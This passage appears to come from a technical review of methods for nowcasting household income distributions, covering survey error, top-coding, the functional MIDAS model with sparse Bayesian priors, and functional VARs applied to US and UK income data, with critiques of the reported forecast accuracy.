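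When samples overlap, forecasts that start from last year's survey carry over sampling error that is correlated with this year's. For the no-change forecast, the contribution of sampling error falls from 2s² to 2s²(1 − ρ). If the true index does not change and the samples are independent, the no-change forecast has an RMSE of 0.0028, compared with 0.0020 for a forecast equal to the true index. With ρ = 0.3, the no-change forecast's RMSE falls to 0.0024, and with ρ = 0.5 the two forecasts would have the same RMSE. Overlap therefore favours forecasts that stay close to the last survey, and part of their success comes from predicting this year's sampling error.

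Overlap between samples also makes the estimate of s somewhat larger than it would be with independent samples. If the standard error of a yearly change is between 0.0018 and 0.0036 and ρ is 0.3, s is between 0.0015 and 0.0031.

Households that refuse to answer cause an error that can last for years. The response rate to the basic monthly survey fell from 82% in March 2019 to 67% in March 2024, according to the Census Bureau's *Using Administrative Data to Evaluate Nonresponse Bias* (2024). The Census Bureau reported a weighted rate of 62.0% for the income supplement itself in 2025. A fall from 82% to 67% also increases sampling error, raising standard errors by about 11% if nothing else changes.

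Nonresponse that varies with income is a larger problem. The Bureau linked addresses to tax records of earnings and found that respondents earned more than nonrespondents, with a wider gap from the 2020 survey onwards. Reweighting the results to correct for this lowered income estimates by 2% to 3% and raised poverty rates by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points. For the 2017 to 2019 surveys, the correction made no significant difference to median income or poverty.

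This bias first appears in incomes for 2019, because the 2020 survey asked about the previous year. It adds 2% to 3% to measured income in that year, about as much as the 2.6% growth in the median in 2025, and a model might count it as an effect of the economy. The bias affects the Gini index less, since an equal percentage error in all incomes leaves the index unchanged. As long as the bias stays constant, it adds no error to the no-change forecast, which repeats it, but a forecast of true incomes would look too low every year.

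### Top-coding

Statistical offices usually top-code, or cap, high incomes to protect the privacy of rich respondents. Households with capped incomes still count as rich, so top-coding distorts measured inequality less than removing them would. The table uses lognormal incomes with σ = 0.8 and a mean of 50,000.

| Cap | Households capped | Variance (billions) | Skewness | Kurtosis | Gini index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
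| 150,000 | 1 in 26 | 1.30 | 1.3 | 4 | 0.399 |
| 250,000 | 1 in 126 | 1.82 | 2.1 | 9 | 0.420 |
| 500,000 | 1 in 1,900 | 2.16 | 3.1 | 19 | 0.428 |
| None | None | 2.24 | 3.7 | 34 | 0.428 |

A cap of 250,000 affects fewer than 1% of households but cuts the variance by 19% and the kurtosis by three-quarters. It lowers the Gini index by 0.008, about twice the typical yearly change in the official index. The effects are probably larger for real incomes, which have a heavier upper tail. Quantiles below the cap do not change. De Polis and colleagues therefore calculate the overall and right-tail fCRPS without anything above the 96th percentile, which is close to the 150,000 line in this example.

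If all incomes in the example grow by 4% a year and the cap remains at 250,000, the measured Gini index falls from 0.420 to 0.415 in five years, even though relative incomes have not changed. Raising the cap then makes inequality appear to jump.

Caps in public data files can lower an index computed from those files without affecting the official one. Limits on what interviewers can record affect the official index as well. The US limit for earnings from a person's longest job stayed at $299,999 from 1985 until the survey of 1993 incomes more than tripled it. Some of that year's 0.021 rise in the index must therefore come from recording high earnings that earlier surveys had cut off, but the switch to computers happened at the same time, and the two effects can't be separated from the index alone.

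## How does the functional MIDAS model nowcast US household income?

Income surveys appear once a year, while most economic indicators appear every quarter. Averaging each indicator over the year is the easiest way to combine them, but it hides the direction of change. Unemployment can have the same yearly average whether it falls from 7% to 5% or rises from 5% to 7%. Mixed data sampling (MIDAS) keeps the quarters separate and gives each its own weight. Eric Ghysels, Pedro Santa-Clara and Rossen Valkanov introduced the method in 2004, and forecasters have since used it to nowcast GDP in Germany and the euro area, according to *Benchmarking Econometric and Machine Learning Methodologies in Nowcasting* (2022). In a working paper of November 2024, Marcellino and colleagues extended it from single numbers to a whole income distribution.

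### From a curve to five equations

The model is a regression whose dependent variable is a curve, the log quantile density (LQD) of year t:

qₜ(τ) = c(τ) + Σₗ Bₗ(τ)·x(t, l) + Σⱼ ∫ Aⱼ(τ, s) qₜ₋ⱼ(s) ds + uₜ(τ)

Here x(t, l) is the list of indicators l quarters before the end of year t. Their coefficients Bₗ(τ) vary with the rank τ, so a rise in unemployment can widen the gaps between incomes at one end of the distribution and narrow them at the other. Aⱼ(τ, s) measures how the gap at rank s in year t − j affects the gap at rank τ in year t, and uₜ(τ) is the error.

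A few dozen yearly distributions are far too few to estimate such coefficients rank by rank. Marcellino and colleagues therefore assume that each coefficient curve is a weighted sum of the K patterns that functional principal component analysis (FPCA) finds in the yearly distributions. The patterns are orthogonal, so multiplying the equation by pattern k and integrating over all ranks leaves an ordinary regression for that pattern's score:

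yₜₖ = cₖ + Σₗ bₖₗ·x(t, l) + Σⱼ aₖⱼ·yₜ₋ⱼ + uₜₖ

where yₜ₋ⱼ is the list of all K scores j years earlier. The US application has five patterns and so five equations. Econometricians call such a system "seemingly unrelated regressions", because only the correlation between the errors links the equations within a year.

In the lognormal example, an indicator changes the distribution by changing the level and tilt of the LQD. Suppose a one-point rise in unemployment lowers the level by 0.01 and raises the tilt by 0.02. At the 90th percentile, where z = 1.28, q changes by −0.01 + 0.02 × 1.28 = 0.016, so the gap between neighbouring percentiles widens by 1.6%. At the 10th percentile, where z = −1.28, q changes by −0.036, so the gap narrows by 3.5%.

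Because of this reduction, the model can forecast only changes in the distribution that are combinations of the five patterns. A new benefit that raised the incomes of the poorest tenth alone might not fit any such combination, even if an indicator reflected it immediately. The equations are also linear, so a two-point rise in an indicator always has twice the effect of a one-point rise. BAFFI's *Marcellino, Hauzenberger, Pfarrhofer and Stelzer develop a new model* describes a separate mixed-frequency model, by Marcellino and other co-authors, that drops linearity and allows the regression function to take almost any smooth shape.

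### More coefficients than years

With p quarterly values of each of n indicators and r yearly lags of the scores, the model has

K·p·n + K²·r

coefficients, not counting the constants. Marcellino and colleagues use 22 indicators. They don't report how many lags they include, but with four quarters of each indicator, the first term is already 5 × 4 × 22 = 440. One lag of the scores adds 25. Each equation then has 93 coefficients and a constant, while the first forecast, for 1998, has only about 30 yearly observations behind it. Least squares has no unique solution in this case, because infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the past perfectly.

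One remedy is to make the weights on successive quarters follow a smooth curve, the *Almon lag polynomial*. For example, let the weight on the value l quarters back be θ₀ + θ₁l + θ₂l². The combined effect of the indicator is then

θ₀ Σ xₗ + θ₁ Σ l·xₗ + θ₂ Σ l²·xₗ

The forecaster calculates these three sums beforehand and uses them as predictors in place of the four quarterly values. The regression remains linear in its coefficients, unlike regressions that use the exponential version of the polynomial, as many MIDAS models do. A polynomial of degree d with k restrictions on its shape needs d + 1 − k coefficients. A cubic whose weight and slope both reach zero at the last lag needs only two, which would reduce the 440 coefficients to 220.

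The polynomial reduces the number of coefficients much more when the two frequencies are far apart. A daily indicator of yearly income would have about 250 values a year, and the same cubic would still need only two coefficients. In the simulations of *UMIDAS*, a study of unrestricted MIDAS regressions, estimating a separate weight for every lag worked better than lag polynomials when the difference in frequency was small. The difference between quarterly and yearly data is small, so the polynomial may help little here.

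### A prior that drops whole indicators

Even 220 coefficients are too many for 30 years, so Marcellino and colleagues use a Bayesian prior that expects most indicators to be irrelevant. Matteo Mogliani and Anna Simoni had developed it for single MIDAS equations in 2021. All the coefficients of one indicator in one equation form a group, θ, and so do those on the past values of one score. For each group, the prior is

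θ = 0 with probability π₀

θ ~ N(0, σ²v·I) with probability 1 − π₀

The first line is the "spike", which removes the indicator from the equation. The second is the "slab", which keeps the indicator but shrinks its coefficients towards zero. σ² is the variance of the equation's error, and v controls how large the coefficients can be. v has a gamma prior with shape (g + 1)/2 and rate λ²/2, where g is the size of the group. Averaging over v gives the slab a density proportional to exp(−λ‖θ‖/σ), where ‖θ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients. This is the group lasso penalty, which treats the quarters of an indicator as a unit.

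The 22 indicators and five scores give each equation 27 groups, with about 134 million possible selections. Each equation makes its own selection, so unemployment can appear in the equation for one pattern but not in the equation for another.

The probability π₀ has a beta prior with parameters c and 1, where c = (1 + 1/G)·Gᵛ, G is the number of groups and the exponent ν is a setting. If ν = 0, the prior expects about 13 of the 27 groups to matter. If ν = 1, it expects about one. A simple case shows how much this choice matters in a short sample. Take a group with one coefficient, a standardised indicator, v = 1 and 29 years of data. The odds that the indicator belongs in the equation are

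[(1 − π₀)/π₀] × exp(C²/(2σ²P)) / √(vP)

where P is the sum of squares of the indicator plus 1/v, and C is the sum of its products with the part of the score that the other predictors leave unexplained. (The paper's appendix prints P with v in place of 1/v, which would make a loose prior shrink more than a tight one.) In the table, the t-statistic is the one that an ordinary regression would give if σ were known.

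| t-statistic | Inclusion probability if π₀ = 1/2 | If π₀ = 28/29 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 56% | 4% |
| 3 | 93% | 34% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 94% |

An indicator that most economists would call significant can therefore have about an even chance of staying in the model or be almost certain to drop out, depending on a setting that 29 observations are too few to outweigh.

### Drawing the coefficients

The errors in the five equations are correlated, since a year that surprises the forecaster in one pattern is likely to do so in others. Estimating all 465 coefficients jointly would be slow, so Marcellino and colleagues rewrite the equations so that each one contains the errors of those before it:

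y₁ = z′θ₁ + ε₁

y₂ = z′θ₂ + α₂₁u₁ + ε₂

and so on, where z holds the predictors, u₁ is the error of the first equation, and the remaining errors ε are uncorrelated. A Gibbs sampler then draws each set of unknowns in turn, given the current values of all the others, and repeats the cycle many times:

1. the coefficients of each group in each equation
2. the links α between the errors
3. the error variances
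4. the scale v of each group
5. the probability π₀ of each equation

The penalty λ adjusts itself while the sampler runs.

Step 1 is easy to get wrong because the first equation's coefficients also affect the later equations, which contain u₁ = y₁ − z′θ₁. A correct draw for equation i must therefore use the data of equations i to K. Andrea Carriero and co-authors published the algorithm in 2019 and corrected it in 2022, and the functional MIDAS model uses the corrected version. Each draw involves only one group, so in the example the computer inverts matrices of at most 4 by 4 instead of 465 by 465.

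A group's inclusion probability is the share of draws in which the group is not zero. Each draw also gives five scores, which the formulas in the earlier sections turn into an LQD and then a distribution.

### A separate regression for each date

The model produces four nowcasts a year, from April to January, each a *direct forecast* with its own regression. The April regression relates each past year's distribution to the data available by that April, which include the first quarter but not the other three, so it does not need forecasts of unemployment or GDP for the rest of the year.

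The functional MIDAS model does not need quarterly income distributions either. This is an advantage because the survey measures yearly income, and the quarterly distributions don't determine the yearly one. Suppose that in every quarter one household receives 10,000 and another 20,000. If the same household always receives more, their yearly incomes are 40,000 and 80,000, with a Gini index of 0.17. If they take turns, both have 60,000 and the index is zero. A model of quarterly distributions, such as that of De Polis and colleagues, therefore needs an assumption about how households change position between quarters, whereas the MIDAS regression predicts the yearly distribution directly from quarterly indicators.

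The drawback is that the model provides no quarterly estimates of inequality. The four regressions are also separate, so the July regression may select different indicators from the April one, and this alone can change the nowcast.

### The simulation

Marcellino and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data, running 500 simulations with 60 years of data and 500 with 120 years. Each year's distribution covered values from 0 to 10 and was determined by three scores. The model had 30 quarterly indicators, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two. Only five indicators affected the first score, seven the second and five the third, and their effects lasted 24 quarters. Without restrictions on the lags, the model would have 2,160 coefficients on the indicators.

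The table compares three models, with average Kullback–Leibler divergences in the first row and RMSEs below it. One is a VAR that uses only the past two years' scores. The other two are MIDAS models, one with the sparse prior described above and one with a *ridge* prior, which shrinks all coefficients smoothly but sets none to exactly zero.

| | VAR, 60 years | Ridge, 60 | Sparse, 60 | VAR, 120 | Ridge, 120 | Sparse, 120 |
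| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Divergence | 0.165 | 0.120 | 0.103 | 0.169 | 0.114 | 0.089 |
| Gini index | 0.062 | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0.063 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| Kurtosis | 2.47 | 1.81 | 1.80 | 2.47 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| Interquartile range | 0.113 | 0.044 | 0.049 | 0.100 | 0.041 | 0.032 |

With 60 years of data, nearly all the improvement in the Gini error comes from using the quarterly data, and the choice of prior makes no difference to it. The sparse prior clearly beats ridge only in the divergence, by 15%. With 120 years, it beats ridge by 22% in the divergence and by 11% in the Gini error. The VAR gains almost nothing from the longer sample because it lacks the information that most affects the scores.

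Marcellino and colleagues also write that the sparse prior correctly selects the relevant indicators with 60 years of data. However, they report only forecast errors, not how often the prior selected the right or wrong indicators.

The simulation favoured the model in several ways. The artificial data follow the model's equations and include irrelevant indicators for the sparse prior to remove. The noise is only 0.2 times the signal, so if that ratio compares variances, the predictors explain about 83% of the variation in the scores. Even the shorter sample is twice as long as the one available for the first US forecast. The results show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but they give little idea of how accurate it would be for real incomes.

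### Results for US incomes

The US test uses survey data from 1968 onwards and nowcasts each year from 1998 to 2023. The 22 quarterly indicators cover output, consumption, disposable income, trade, federal spending and receipts, employment, unemployment, working hours, hourly earnings, housing starts, consumer prices, share prices, two interest rates and consumer expectations. Most enter as growth rates. None of them measures how incomes differ between households. The closest are three series of average hourly earnings, one for all production and nonsupervisory workers and one each for those in construction and manufacturing, but these contain little information about the top of the distribution or people without jobs.

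The ridge model has two versions, one with free weights on the quarters and one with an Almon polynomial. In both, the prior centres the coefficient on each score's own previous value at 0.8 and all others at zero. The strength of the shrinkage is chosen to maximise the model's fit to past data after a penalty for complexity. The two benchmarks, a VAR with a flat prior and a Bayesian VAR, use only past distributions, so their errors are the same at all four dates.

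| Average divergence | April | July | October | January |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat VAR | 0.1612 | 0.1612 | 0.1612 | 0.1612 |
| Bayesian VAR | 0.0242 | 0.0242 | 0.0242 | 0.0242 |
| Ridge, free weights | 0.0116 | 0.0118 | 0.0117 | 0.0117 |
| Ridge, Almon | 0.0114 | 0.0115 | 0.0105 | 0.0106 |
| Sparse | 0.0090 | 0.0129 | 0.0088 | 0.0109 |

| RMSE of the Gini index | April | July | October | January |
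| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat VAR | 0.399 | 0.399 | 0.399 | 0.399 |
| Bayesian VAR | 0.068 | 0.068 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| Ridge, free weights | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Ridge, Almon | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.023 | 0.022 |
| Sparse | 0.023 | 0.030 | 0.019 | 0.026 |

The sparse model beats the Bayesian VAR on all 14 accuracy measures at all four dates. Its divergence is 47% to 64% lower, and its Gini error is 55% to 72% lower.

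The MIDAS model does not improve on the simple VAR at the bottom of the distribution, although Marcellino and colleagues write that it is better on every measure. At the 5th percentile, the flat VAR has the lowest average quantile loss of the five models, at 0.0053, compared with 0.0064 to 0.0069 for the sparse model. At the 20th percentile, the flat VAR beats both ridge models at every date. A forecaster interested only in poverty might therefore have done well with the flat VAR, even though it looks worst overall.

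Whether the sparse prior or ridge is more accurate depends on the measure. Compared with ridge with free weights, the sparse model is more accurate in 25 of the 56 comparisons, less accurate in 30 and tied in one. It is more accurate in 17 of the 20 comparisons of quantile losses, but ridge is more accurate in 23 of the 28 comparisons for the mean, variance, skewness, kurtosis, interquartile range, Gini index and coefficient of variation, including three of the four for the Gini index. The Almon polynomial lowers the ridge model's divergence but raises its Gini error at every date. This fits the finding of *UMIDAS* that free weights do well when the frequencies are close.

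### Do later quarters help?

The sparse model's nowcast should improve as more of the year's data arrive, but it does not. Its divergence is 43% higher in July than in April, falls in October and rises by 24% in January, when data for the whole year are available. Its Gini error rises and falls in the same pattern. A single year with a divergence 0.1 higher in July than in April would be enough to explain the first rise. Another likely cause is that the model selects its indicators afresh for each date, and small differences in the data can change the selection.

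The errors of the ridge model with free weights barely change from April to January. With the Almon polynomial, both the divergence and the Gini error fall by about 7% over the year. The last three quarters of data therefore add little accuracy in any of the models.

The large advantage over the Bayesian VAR is already present in April, with only one quarter of data from the current year, so its source is unclear. The previous year's indicators may help predict this year's distribution. But the Bayesian VAR is also a weak benchmark, because its breakdown at the 95th percentile probably raised many of its other average errors. A cleaner test would compare the ridge model with and without the indicators, keeping the same prior, so that any difference in accuracy would be due to the quarterly data.

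The April and July errors are probably too low, because those nowcasts use the previous year's survey before its release in September.

### Which indicators the model selects

For the January nowcasts, the most relevant indicators are the unemployment rate, the number of people unemployed for at least 27 weeks, nonfarm employment, consumer spending, federal spending and the S&P 500 share index. GDP and exports mattered in some periods but less in recent years. The past values of the first, second and fourth scores almost always stay in the model, so those patterns are persistent. The equations for the second and third scores use many indicators, while those for the first, fourth and fifth use few.

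The list is plausible, since job losses reduce incomes mostly in the lower half of the distribution and share prices are related to the incomes of the rich. However, inclusion probabilities don't show the direction of an effect or which households it concerns. Determining these would require the coefficients and the shapes of the five patterns. Several indicators also carry much the same information. When unemployment rises, employment usually falls, and the prior may keep either one or alternate between them. GDP could therefore become less relevant in the model because another indicator has replaced it, even if growth still affects the income distribution.

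### How large is a Gini error of 0.02?

Marcellino and colleagues don't state whether they calculate the Gini index from money income or from the transformed income x that the model uses. Readers need to know this before comparing these errors with official figures.

The other errors are also clear evidence that the forecasts are of x, not money income. The sparse model's RMSE for kurtosis is about 0.3, and the kurtosis of money income is far too large and erratic to forecast that accurately. It was 75 in an Italian survey of 7,958 households, according to *Income inequality estimation with gamma mixtures* (2026). In the lognormal example it was 34 for money income but 4.2 for x, so an error of 0.3 is believable only for x. The errors in the coefficient of variation, 1.2 to 1.6 for the MIDAS models, must be in percent. Errors of that size in the ratio itself would be larger than the ratio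 and inconsistent with errors of about 0.04 in both the mean and the variance.

Errors in the Gini index of x can be roughly compared with errors in the official index. When σ rises from 0.8 to 0.9 in the lognormal example, the index for money income rises by 0.047 and the index for x by 0.037, from 0.337 to 0.373. Changes in the index of x are therefore about three-quarters as large. The no-change forecast of the official index had an RMSE of 0.0039 over the same 26 years, which corresponds to about 0.003 for x. The index of x also changes by 0.002 to 0.003 if income growth differs from growth in GDP per head by 3%, so the likely RMSE of a no-change forecast for x is about 0.004.

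The MIDAS models have errors of 0.019 to 0.030, about five to eight times as large. This comparison is approximate, because real incomes are not lognormal and the public survey files have their own breaks and top-codes, but the effects of these would have to be very large to account for the difference. Repeating the last distribution would probably have predicted the Gini index much better than any model in the table.

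Marcellino and colleagues include neither a no-change forecast nor any significance tests. By contrast, Cornwall and Gindelsky (2025), in *Nowcasting Distributional National Accounts for the United States*, compare their inequality nowcasts with naive models. *Machine Learning Time Series Regressions with an Application to Nowcasting* (2020), which applies a similar group penalty to a MIDAS model of GDP, reports Diebold–Mariano statistics comparing its nowcasts with the New York Fed's.

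Errors this large are surprising, since the model has last year's scores and could in principle repeat them. One possible cause is error in the distribution's location. The LQD doesn't supply the median or another fixed point, and none of the five equations forecasts one. The model presumably adds up the gaps between incomes from a fixed lowest income, so any error among the poorest households would shift the predicted incomes of everyone above them. The RMSE for the mean of x is about 0.04. If average household income is a third higher than GDP per head, the mean of x is about 1.2, and raising every x by 0.04 lowers the Gini index by 3%, or 0.01. Location errors alone could thus account for about half of the error in the index.

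Shrinkage may explain some of the rest. The ridge prior centres the coefficient on last year's score at 0.8, and a coefficient of 0.8 pulls every forecast a fifth of the way back to the historical average. US inequality has mostly risen since 1968, so recent values lie well above that average. If the index of x is 0.04 above it, a forecast that follows the prior will be about 0.008 too low even in a year when nothing changes. The sparse prior centres this coefficient at zero, so all of the persistence has to come from the data. Centring it at 1 would make no change the model's starting forecast, and the indicators would be needed only to predict the change.

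## What is gained by modelling the quarterly distributions that no survey observes?

Some economists avoid the separate MIDAS regressions by estimating GDP, unemployment and other quarterly series jointly with an income distribution for every quarter, even if no survey measures that distribution. The forecaster can then use a single model for every date, update it whenever a new figure appears, and get a quarterly series for inequality. The drawback is that the model needs an assumption about how households change position between quarters, and this assumption is hard to test.

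### A VAR that includes a distribution

Most of this work builds on the functional VAR that Chang, Chen and Schorfheide (2021) developed in *Heterogeneity and Aggregate Fluctuations* to study how the US economy and the distribution of earnings affect each other. They had a sample of earnings for every quarter. They write the log density of earnings as a weighted sum of K fixed splines, ζ₁ to ζ_K, so only the coefficients α₁ to α_K change from quarter to quarter.

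One spline is a straight line, and each of the others is a cubic that affects the density only below a certain earnings level. The log density is therefore linear at the top, so the density falls exponentially there. The researchers chose this design because, with a cubic at the top, the density rose again above the survey's top code in some quarters.

They fit the coefficients separately for each quarter by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed sample most probable. For n workers with earnings x₁ to xₙ, the average log-likelihood is

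(1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ αₖζₖ(xᵢ) − log ∫ exp(Σₖ αₖζₖ(x)) dx

Setting its derivative with respect to αₖ to zero makes the average of ζₖ under the fitted density equal to the sample average of ζₖ. The fit therefore uses only K averages from thousands of records.

The next step puts the coefficients into an ordinary VAR with the macroeconomic series. If wₜ lists both, then

wₜ = c + Φwₜ₋₁ + uₜ

Some entries of Φ describe how last quarter's GDP affects this quarter's distribution, and others describe how last quarter's distribution affects this quarter's GDP. The errors uₜ can also be correlated, so unexpected changes in GDP and the distribution can be related within the same quarter.

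A Bayesian criterion that weighs fit against complexity selects K. When Chang and Schorfheide later applied the method to monthly data on earnings and quarterly data on consumption, the criterion selected ten coefficients for earnings and six for the smoother distribution of consumption. With ten coefficients, six macroeconomic variables and a single lag, each equation already has 17 parameters. Huber and colleagues reduce the number of parameters by replacing the splines with a few principal components.

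The fitted coefficients contain sampling error, which shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Chang, Chen and Schorfheide therefore treat each fitted coefficient as the true one plus noise, and their model gives less weight to smaller samples. *Beyond Aggregate VARs* (2026) describes each distribution as a mixture of simple ones and estimates the mixtures and the macroeconomic dynamics together from the individual records, so it needs no separate fitting step.

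### How the filter fills in the quarters

British incomes are harder to model because the survey gives only yearly figures. De Polis and colleagues enter each year's coefficients in the fourth quarter and treat the other three quarters as missing. The approach comes from earlier research on regional output. *Timely Estimates of Household Income Growth and Income Inequality* (Koop, 2023) explains that official output figures for UK regions were yearly until 2012, and that economists used mixed-frequency VARs to produce quarterly estimates.

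The result is a *state-space model*, which has one equation for how the hidden variables move and another for how they relate to the data. The hidden quarterly coefficients follow a VAR with the macroeconomic series, and the yearly coefficients are their average plus an error:

α(year) = ¼(α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄) + error

The *Kalman filter* estimates the hidden values. It predicts the next quarter, compares the prediction with the new data, and corrects every hidden value in proportion to the prediction error. The proportion is the covariance between the hidden value and the new figure, divided by the variance of the new figure. Suppose the prediction errors for GDP growth and a coefficient have a correlation of 0.5. If GDP growth is two standard deviations above its prediction, the filter raises the coefficient by one of its own standard deviations. This removes a quarter of the variance of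 the coefficient's prediction error, and the rest remains until the survey comes out.

The survey then leads to a revision of all four quarters. Suppose a coefficient starts the year at a known value and the yearly average turns out to be 1 higher than predicted. With no other data and no sampling error, the filter makes these corrections:

| Assumed behaviour of the coefficient | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
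| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random walk (each change is permanent) | 0.53 | 0.93 | 1.20 | 1.33 |
| Independent from quarter to quarter | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The data are the same in both rows, so the quarterly pattern comes entirely from the assumption. Macroeconomic series can add information about timing, but only to the extent that the model has estimated their link with the distribution correctly. Quarterly inequality estimates from such a model are therefore much weaker evidence than yearly estimates from a survey.

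The pattern does matter for forecasting. If the coefficient follows a random walk, the best forecast for next year is its level at the end of this year, 1.33, whereas a no-change forecast would repeat this year's average of 1. A yearly regression can capture part of this advantage by adding a fraction of the last yearly change to that average.

### Four quarters do not add up to a year

As the example of two households taking turns showed, the quarterly distributions don't determine the distribution of yearly income. They do set an upper limit on its inequality. Let X_q be the income of a randomly chosen household in quarter q and X′_q that of another. The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so

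E|Σ X_q − Σ X′_q| ≤ Σ E|X_q − X′_q|

The Gini index times mean income equals half the average income gap between two households. The yearly Gini index therefore cannot exceed the average of the quarterly ones, weighted by each quarter's mean income. The two are equal only if no households change rank during the year.

The size of the gap depends on how closely a household's income in one quarter resembles its income in another. If the mean and variance are the same in every quarter and any two quarters have correlation ρ, then

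CV(year) = CV(quarter) × √[(1 + 3ρ)/4]

where CV is the coefficient of variation.

| Correlation between quarters | Yearly CV as a share of quarterly CV |
| --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 96% |
| 0.8 | 92% |
| 0.6 | 84% |
| 0 | 50% |

If ρ fell from 0.9 to 0.8, the yearly coefficient of variation would fall by 4% even if the quarterly distributions did not change. If the Gini index fell in the same proportion, it would drop from 0.45 to about 0.43. That drop is more than twice the largest yearly change in the US index since 2010.

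Averaging the spline coefficients ignores such movements. Since the coefficients describe log densities, their average describes a geometric mean of the four quarterly densities:

p(year) ∝ (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^¼

If all four quarterly densities are the same, the yearly density is the same too. For actual quarterly incomes, expressed at yearly rates, this would be true only if each household's income stayed the same in every quarter or households' changes in rank somehow cancelled out. Each hidden distribution is therefore closer to the yearly distribution that would result if that quarter's conditions lasted all year, and is not the distribution of what households received in that quarter.

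This does little harm as long as households change places at about the same rate every year. It is more of a problem in a year with many short spells of unemployment. Many people may have no earnings in one quarter, but over the whole year the loss is spread across more households and is smaller for each. A model fitted to longer recessions could then predict too large a rise in yearly inequality.

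The geometric mean is less of a concern. If log incomes have a standard deviation of 0.8 in two quarters and 0.9 in the other two, with the same centre, the method gives 0.846 for the year. Slides by De Polis and colleagues from May 2025 compare averaged quarterly densities with yearly ones for 1979 and 2008. The comparison can show whether averaging distorts the shape of the density, but not how often households change places in the distribution.

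Panel data, which follow the same people over time, could measure that. *Functional vs. Panel Approaches*, by Ettmeier, Kim and Schorfheide, compares the functional VAR with a model built on such data. But Chang and Schorfheide note that many countries, including the US, lack good panel data at a frequency suited to studying the business cycle.

### Do macroeconomic data improve the British estimates?

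In their latest results, presented in January 2026, De Polis and colleagues estimate the incomes of the UK workforce, employed and unemployed, for 1990 to 2022. Their main model has six spline coefficients and six quarterly series: inflation, GDP per head, consumption per head, unemployment, labour's share of national income, and the Bank of England's interest rate. They compare it with a model that uses only the income data.

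The table shows the fCRPS, the squared gap between the forecast and observed cumulative distributions, for the model without macroeconomic data relative to the main model. A value of 1.46 means that its fCRPS is 46% higher. P-values from Diebold–Mariano tests are in brackets.

| Estimate made | Whole distribution | Lowest fifth | Middle three-fifths | Top fifth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At any date | 1.46 (0.010) | 2.81 (0.000) | 1.60 (0.007) | 0.74 (0.998) |
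| Before the year (forecast) | 1.50 (0.029) | 2.91 (0.000) | 1.67 (0.023) | 0.66 (0.998) |
| During the year (nowcast) | 1.17 (0.524) | 2.15 (0.005) | 1.21 (0.521) | 0.82 (0.930) |
| After the year (backcast) | 1.30 (0.467) | 2.22 (0.016) | 1.35 (0.539) | 0.99 (0.592) |

The overall figure of 1.46 mostly reflects forecasts made before the year began. There is no convincing evidence that macroeconomic data improve nowcasts or backcasts of the whole distribution. This is surprising, because a nowcaster has data on the year itself, while a forecaster has to predict them.

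The main model's fCRPS is 6.0 for forecasts, 5.4 for nowcasts and 3.4 for backcasts, so most of the improvement comes after the year has ended. The main reason is probably that the previous year's survey, published with a delay of about 18 months, comes out around the middle of the following year. One more survey therefore seems to improve accuracy more than four quarters of macroeconomic data do.

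The lowest fifth is the exception. Without macroeconomic data, the left-tail error more than doubles at every horizon. Although that tail measure is improper, an effect at the bottom makes economic sense. In a separate exercise, De Polis and colleagues estimate how a rise in interest rates affects incomes. After a year, income is 4.3% lower at the 5th percentile and 2.5% lower at the 10th, with no change at the 80th or above. (They give the size of the rise as one percentage point in one place and ten in another, so the pattern across households is more informative than the amounts.)

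US earnings follow a similar pattern. *Incorporating Micro Data into Macro Models Using Pseudo VARs* (Koop, McIntyre and colleagues, 2026) replaces the density with "pseudo-individuals", groups of workers who share characteristics such as age, sex and education. Each group's earnings become a variable in a large VAR, and random draws from all the groups rebuild the full distribution. In an upswing, earnings rise most for young workers and for low earners, particularly men and people without a college education. Chang and Schorfheide find that looser monetary policy reduces earnings inequality mainly because unemployed people find jobs. They model the share of people with zero earnings separately from the density of positive earnings. This separation would also suit a nowcaster, since unemployment figures come out long before income surveys.

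### How stable are these results?

The May 2025 version had different conclusions. It used four spline coefficients and eight macroeconomic series, including hours worked and output per hour.

| fCRPS without macroeconomic data, relative to the main model | May 2025 | January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole distribution | 1.05 (p = 0.152) | 1.46 (p = 0.010) |
| Lowest fifth | 0.90 (p = 0.715) | 2.81 (p = 0.000) |
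| Middle three-fifths | 1.23 (p = 0.001) | 1.60 (p = 0.007) |
| Top fifth | 1.02 (p = 0.395) | 0.74 (p = 0.998) |

In the 2025 version, the simpler model was slightly better at the bottom of the distribution and slightly worse at the top, the opposite of the later result. Only the gain in the middle appears in both versions. The size and location of the gain therefore depend heavily on the specification.

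The higher ratio in 2026 may also reflect a weaker benchmark. In 2025, De Polis and colleagues tested the model without macroeconomic data using four and eight coefficients. Its fCRPS was 1.05 times the main model's with four coefficients and 1.64 times with eight. Extra coefficients evidently made the simple model much worse, so moving from four to six could have raised the ratio even if the main model had not improved. Comparing the main model's fCRPS across the two versions would settle this, but it was 0.77 in one and 5.27 in the other, which suggests that they use different scales.

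Some of the p-values are hard to reconcile with the ratios. If the tests are one-sided, as they appear to be, a p-value above 0.5 should accompany a ratio below 1, but nowcasts of the whole distribution have a ratio of 1.17 and a p-value of 0.524. This could happen if the ratios are averages of separate ratios for each forecast. If each of two models has twice the other's error in half of the years, the ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25 even though the models are equally accurate. This kind of average always favours the model in the denominator.

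The 2025 results probably contain an example. In one table, which reports "average relative performance", the simple model's squared error for median income is 1.97 times the main model's. In another table, it is 1.02 times. A ratio of average errors would be easier to interpret.

The comparison also leaves the value of the quarterly structure unclear. De Polis and colleagues describe the simple model as containing only yearly coefficients, so it apparently lacks both the macroeconomic data and the unobserved quarterly distributions. A yearly VAR with yearly averages of the same six series would separate their effects. They did test two VARs of income quantiles, one with macroeconomic data and one without, and the fCRPS was 1.6 and 2.2 times the main model's. But they included neither a no-change forecast nor a direct MIDAS-type regression.

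### Combining several surveys

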